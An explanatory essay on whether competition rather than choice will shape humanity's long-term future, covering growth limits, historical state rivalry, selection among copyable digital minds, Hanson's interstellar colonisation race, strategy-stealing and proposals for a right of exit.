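No economy could grow at these rates for a thousand years. At 10 per cent a year it would grow to more than 10⁴¹ times its original size. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If each civilisation starts at our present level, has its own star like the Sun, and needs energy in proportion to its output, the faster one will use all of its star's energy after about 321 years. It will then be about 19 times as large as the slower one, which will catch up 34 years later.

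Using energy more efficiently would let both grow for longer. But in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi argues that most tasks probably have a best possible method under the laws of nature, so improvements must eventually become small.

Spreading to other stars would not restore the old growth rates. Since nothing travels faster than light, a civilisation that has been expanding for t years can have spread at most t light years from where it started. The volume of a sphere with that radius grows by about 3/t a year, which is 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a millennium. By then, a civilisation's size depends mainly on how quickly it claims territory.

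The faster civilisation might use its temporary lead to conquer the other. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to 95 per cent. Britain was one of the freer states of its time, but it used its lead to rule hundreds of millions of people who had no say.

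A poorer civilisation can also survive if attacking it would do the attacker too much harm. Assadi puts North Korea's economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its wealth would. Such defences might hold against a rival 19 times as rich but fail against one 9,000 times as rich.

A singleton has no rival to outgrow it, unless it meets a civilisation from another planet. Nobody has found evidence of one, and the nearest may be too far away to reach us. If a stronger civilisation did arrive, it might end a dictator's rule without helping his subjects, since it would have no obvious reason to care about them. Assadi mentions that competition could restart whenever two planets' civilisations met. A society that had given up military strength to live decently might therefore be in danger long after it had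 solved its problems at home.

### What competition has favoured in the past

Competition between human groups has often changed how people live, and its best-known result, the spread of farming, made many of them worse off. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering. If a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, and a fifth of either group can fight, the farmers have 200 fighters against 20. They can win even if they are hungrier and sicker than the foragers. Assadi cites research that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming.

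Assadi uses farming as an example of an "evolutionary future", where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He admitted to Hear This Idea that early farmers left no memoirs explaining their decisions, so we have to guess what they would have preferred. Farming eventually made modern medicine possible, but the people who lost their way of life to it gained nothing from that.

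In *Ultrasociety* (2016), the scientist Peter Turchin argues that war taught people to cooperate in ever larger groups, because large, united groups defeated small, divided ones. But many of the first large states were extremely despotic. Their kings claimed to be gods or close to them, and some sacrificed their subjects. Turchin thinks that further competition later restrained such rulers. Horsemen from the Eurasian steppe threatened the farming empires, which needed bigger armies and the loyalty of more people, and new religions taught that kings had duties to the poor. If he is right, war first encouraged despotism and later discouraged it. The later restraint came partly from rulers' need for willing soldiers, and an army of machines would remove that need.

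The historian Walter Scheidel gives a more encouraging example in *Escape from Rome* (2019). He argues that Europe grew rich largely because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire after it fell. Warring kings had to bargain with nobles, cities and parliaments for money. People could also take their skills elsewhere. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, well over 100,000 Protestants left, and the Netherlands, England and Prussia welcomed them. China's government, by contrast, could end its great ocean voyages in the 1430s without worrying that a rival Chinese court would continue them.

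European history is probably the best evidence that competition between states restrains rulers, but that competition mainly protected people whom another ruler wanted or who had something to bargain with. Between the 16th and 19th centuries, Europeans and their colonists put more than 12 million enslaved Africans on ships bound for the Americas. Rivalry over sugar and trade gave European governments a reason to expand slavery.

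European rivalry could also destroy a relatively free state. In Poland-Lithuania, the nobles elected the king and could block laws in parliament. In 1791 the country adopted a constitution that gave townspeople more rights. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria, all ruled by absolute monarchs, had divided the whole country among themselves. Domar argued that Russia's wars had earlier led it to tie peasants to the land so that they could support its soldiers. Military competition favoured whatever institutions produced strong armies, which could include parliaments or serfdom.

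### Selection among minds that can be copied

Human institutions take generations to spread, but digital minds could change much faster, because their owners could copy the most useful ones and edit the rest. Suppose a workforce starts with equal numbers of minds that want time off and minds that care only about work. If the ratio of devoted workers to the others grows by 5 per cent a month, it reaches about 131 to 1 after 100 months, even if nobody decides that digital minds should stop wanting leisure.

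Assadi suggests that such minds might come to enjoy their work more, or become more afraid of doing it badly. If joy and fear raise output equally, an owner who cares only about output has no reason to prefer joy. Assadi also repeats Bostrom's more extreme suggestion that digital minds might lose conscious experience altogether if it did not help them compete. They would then be unable to suffer, but their lives could not go well for them either.

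Most people in rich countries can now do some things that don't help them compete, because output has grown faster than population. Hanson calls this unusual period the "dreamtime". If population keeps growing after output stops, incomes will fall back towards what people need to survive. Human birth rates may never cause this, and Assadi told Hear This Idea that he was unsure whether groups with many children must eventually take over. Digital minds are a more likely cause, since a few that wanted to multiply could fill all the available computers very quickly.

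Rapid change also protects some uncompetitive customs for now, because new technology often changes what is advantageous before competition has eliminated them. Assadi points out that if technology eventually stops improving, even a slight advantage will have time to spread.

### A race through empty space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what competition might do to colonists spreading from star to star. He assumes that they have different aims, act independently, and can keep any unclaimed star system they reach first. Each colony uses local resources to build "seeds", craft that fly on and found new colonies. Most seeds are lost on the way. The average number of colonies that each colony founds is

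G = (seeds launched) / (seeds needed for one to succeed).

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 succeeds, so it founds two new colonies (G = 2). Because its descendants are multiplying, some of them can leave each star sooner, with fewer seeds, and still keep up their numbers. Those that do pull ahead. This continues until the colonists at the front found only one new colony each, and any who left even sooner would die out.

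Colonists at the front then have nothing to spare for the weak or for anything else that doesn't speed them up. If some of them divert a tenth of their seed budget to their people's welfare, they each found 0.9 colonies instead of one. After 50 generations, about five colonies remain for every 1,000 that started (0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005). If they saved up for longer at each star instead, they would fall behind and find the best stars taken.

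In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) compares competitive space colonisation to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Each colony uses up its star's most accessible resources to reach the next star a little earlier, even though no tyrant is in charge. An agreement might prevent this, but it would have to come early. Hanson argues that once enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, nobody behind them can punish or reward them effectively.

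He expects life at the frontier to be about as hard as it is for most wild animals, though he thinks the colonists could still be happy. He claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

The result depends on many generations of colonies. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-distance settlement, which has few generations and so gives selection less time to work. According to *Relativistic Colonization*, Armstrong and Sandberg argued that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. Each probe could then copy itself and send the copies to every star in its galaxy. With only two generations, colonists who spent a tenth of their budget on welfare would still have 81 per cent as many colonies as those who spent none of theirs on it.

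### Racing first and being kind later

A civilisation with good aims could also expand as fast as the most ruthless one and spend its resources on welfare only after the race. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman. A probe needs a huge amount of information to build a new colony, and instructions about what to do afterwards would add very little to it. If those instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years.

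The race would also end, because the expanding universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so a tiny disadvantage would have only limited time to build up. After the race, the kinder civilisation could keep its share if defence takes few resources. Hanson assumes that it does, at least against invasion, since even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to take it over. He is less confident that this holds for weapons that destroy a colony from a distance.

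AI safety researchers use the term "strategy-stealing" for the idea that when a ruthless group finds a good way to gain power, a group with better aims can copy the method and use the power for those aims. This works well when the aims can wait. For example, a civilisation that hopes to create trillions of happy people can postpone doing so for a million years and lose little.

A civilisation cannot postpone respect for people who already exist in the same way. Suppose a rival builds its probes faster by forcing digital minds to work and deleting those that tire. A civilisation that copies this method will oppress its own workers for as long as the race lasts, and it cannot later compensate those it deleted. If it refuses, it will be slower. It may also fall behind if it won't lie to its rivals or seize a smallholder's field for a launch site. Strategy-stealing may therefore protect a civilisation's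 plans for the distant future at the expense of people alive during the race.

*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* lists several other problems. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check, and counting conquered stars is easier than judging whether people's lives are going well. Simple goals are also easier to coordinate around. Strategy-stealing may also fail when one side can threaten to destroy what the other values. For example, a rival that cares only about territory could threaten the people of a civilisation that cares about them, without being vulnerable to the same threat itself.

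An agreement to slow down could remove some of the pressure. Two civilisations that both want to use the galaxies they reach would both gain from it, because they would avoid burning half of those galaxies in a race. But a civilisation that values expansion for its own sake has no reason to accept. Millidge's argument that competition leads to cooperation helps little here, because it relies on groups that gain by working together, and Hanson expects colonies at the front to interact little.

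The surest protection against a civilisation of this kind would be to watch everyone able to launch a probe and stop those with the wrong aims from founding one. An authority strong enough to do this could also suppress any society it disliked.

### Assadi's three ways to escape competition

Assadi describes three conditions, any of which might let people choose their future rather than leave it to competition. The first is a world government, which could ban a practice everywhere. The second is for independent powers to coordinate closely enough to have the same effect. The third is a defensive advantage so strong that a society can ignore its rivals without losing its territory.

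If an unchosen future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

Someone who puts these at 70, 60 and 50 per cent should therefore think an unchosen future at least 21 per cent likely, leaving aside the chance of human extinction or a takeover by AI. The three figures are invented, and Assadi does not offer his own. The true probability could be higher, because even a world government might leave competition alone. He argues only that people who dismiss the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

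Each condition would also make it easier for an oppressive ruler to survive.

| Condition | How it could protect a decent society | How it could protect a tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| World government | Nobody may gain an advantage by mistreating people | The government has no foreign rivals |
| Strong coordination | Rivals agree to give up harmful practices | Rulers agree to help one another against their subjects |
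| Strong defence | A kind but poorer society can keep its way of life | Foreign armies cannot free the subjects of a cruel one |

A world government would face the least outside pressure, and Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that stagnation might even make a totalitarian one more stable. Hanson suggests that a world government might also "rot", as old firms and software tend to do, because no competitor would force it to stay efficient. This could eventually bring down a tyranny, but its subjects might live under a decaying government for a very long time first.

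Coordination has worked without a world government. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey, whom the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied, drew lots for numbered fishing sites, moved along one place each day and policed the system themselves. Countries agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Military agreements are harder because they can change the balance of power. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and divide the disputed land accordingly. The country with the larger share is now stronger and may demand more.

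One proposed solution is for rivals to jointly build a machine that enforces their treaty. But Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how hard it would be to trust such a machine. Contestants had to write code for checking nuclear warheads, and the code had to look sound but be capable of giving false results. The winning program could identify an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling a weapon it had kept.

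Rulers can also coordinate against their own people. In 1849 the Russian tsar sent an army to help the Austrian emperor crush a revolution in Hungary. Peace between the two empires made the Hungarians less likely to win.

Assadi suggests the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean as an example of defensive advantage. They could keep foraging partly because farmers long lacked ships that could reach them. Distances between stars might protect future societies in the same way. But an isolated dictatorship would be just as safe from invasion, and its subjects would have even less chance of leaving than people on an island.

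### Oppression behind secure borders

International law already gives governments some protection from one another. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) traces the principle of non-interference to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and notes that the United Nations Charter includes it. The principle helps to prevent wars of conquest, since invaders often claim to be liberators. But it also protects governments that murder their own people. Vietnam's invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in January 1979. Later that year, the UN General Assembly called for foreign troops to leave and let the Khmer Rouge's representatives keep Cambodia's seat. Cold War rivalries had a lot to do with these decisions, but non-interference gave governments a respectable way to justify them.

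Ramsahoye worries that AI could turn such protection into what he calls "meta-dystopian enclosure". Each society would have defences that no outsider could break, and AI systems would examine everything that crossed its borders. Thousands of small tyrannies could then exist in a completely peaceful world. Good societies would be safe from them, but the people living under them could not leave or learn much about the alternatives.

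As a remedy, Ramsahoye proposes that international law protect people's freedom to leave one society and enter another. This builds on the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a world of many different communities that people choose for themselves. He adds that groups who dislike every existing society should be able to found a new one. If a regime traps its members, other societies might use targeted, non-violent measures against it.

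A right to leave can put pressure on a government. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949, when it was founded, and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through it. Their departure encouraged protests at home, and the Wall opened that November. But East Germans had an unusual advantage, because West Germany treated them as citizens and took them in.

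People may be free to leave a country but have nowhere to go because no other country wants them. In July 1938, 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria. The Nazi government was still letting Jews emigrate, while taking most of their property, but nearly every country at the meeting refused to admit many more. Societies that compete for members will usually want productive ones, so the right to leave would be worth little to the sick and the old unless some society had a duty to admit them and somebody paid for their care.

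Open borders can also make a society easier to take over. In a section of *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Aaron Aggarwal argues that barriers that keep out a hostile culture also trap a society's own members and silence dissent. Border controls would have to stop aggressors and still let individuals through. Aggarwal leaves open whether this is possible once AI has made propaganda much more powerful.

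Digital minds would need more protection than a right of exit. Ramsahoye points out that a state might design its members never to want to leave, and the right would not help them. Even if a digital mind did want to leave, a regime could send one copy abroad and keep another at work. To prevent this, inspectors would have to search every computer in the country for hidden copies, including any that the regime had switched off and stored. They would need access to the country's most secret military systems, and a government that feared invasion would have good reason to refuse.
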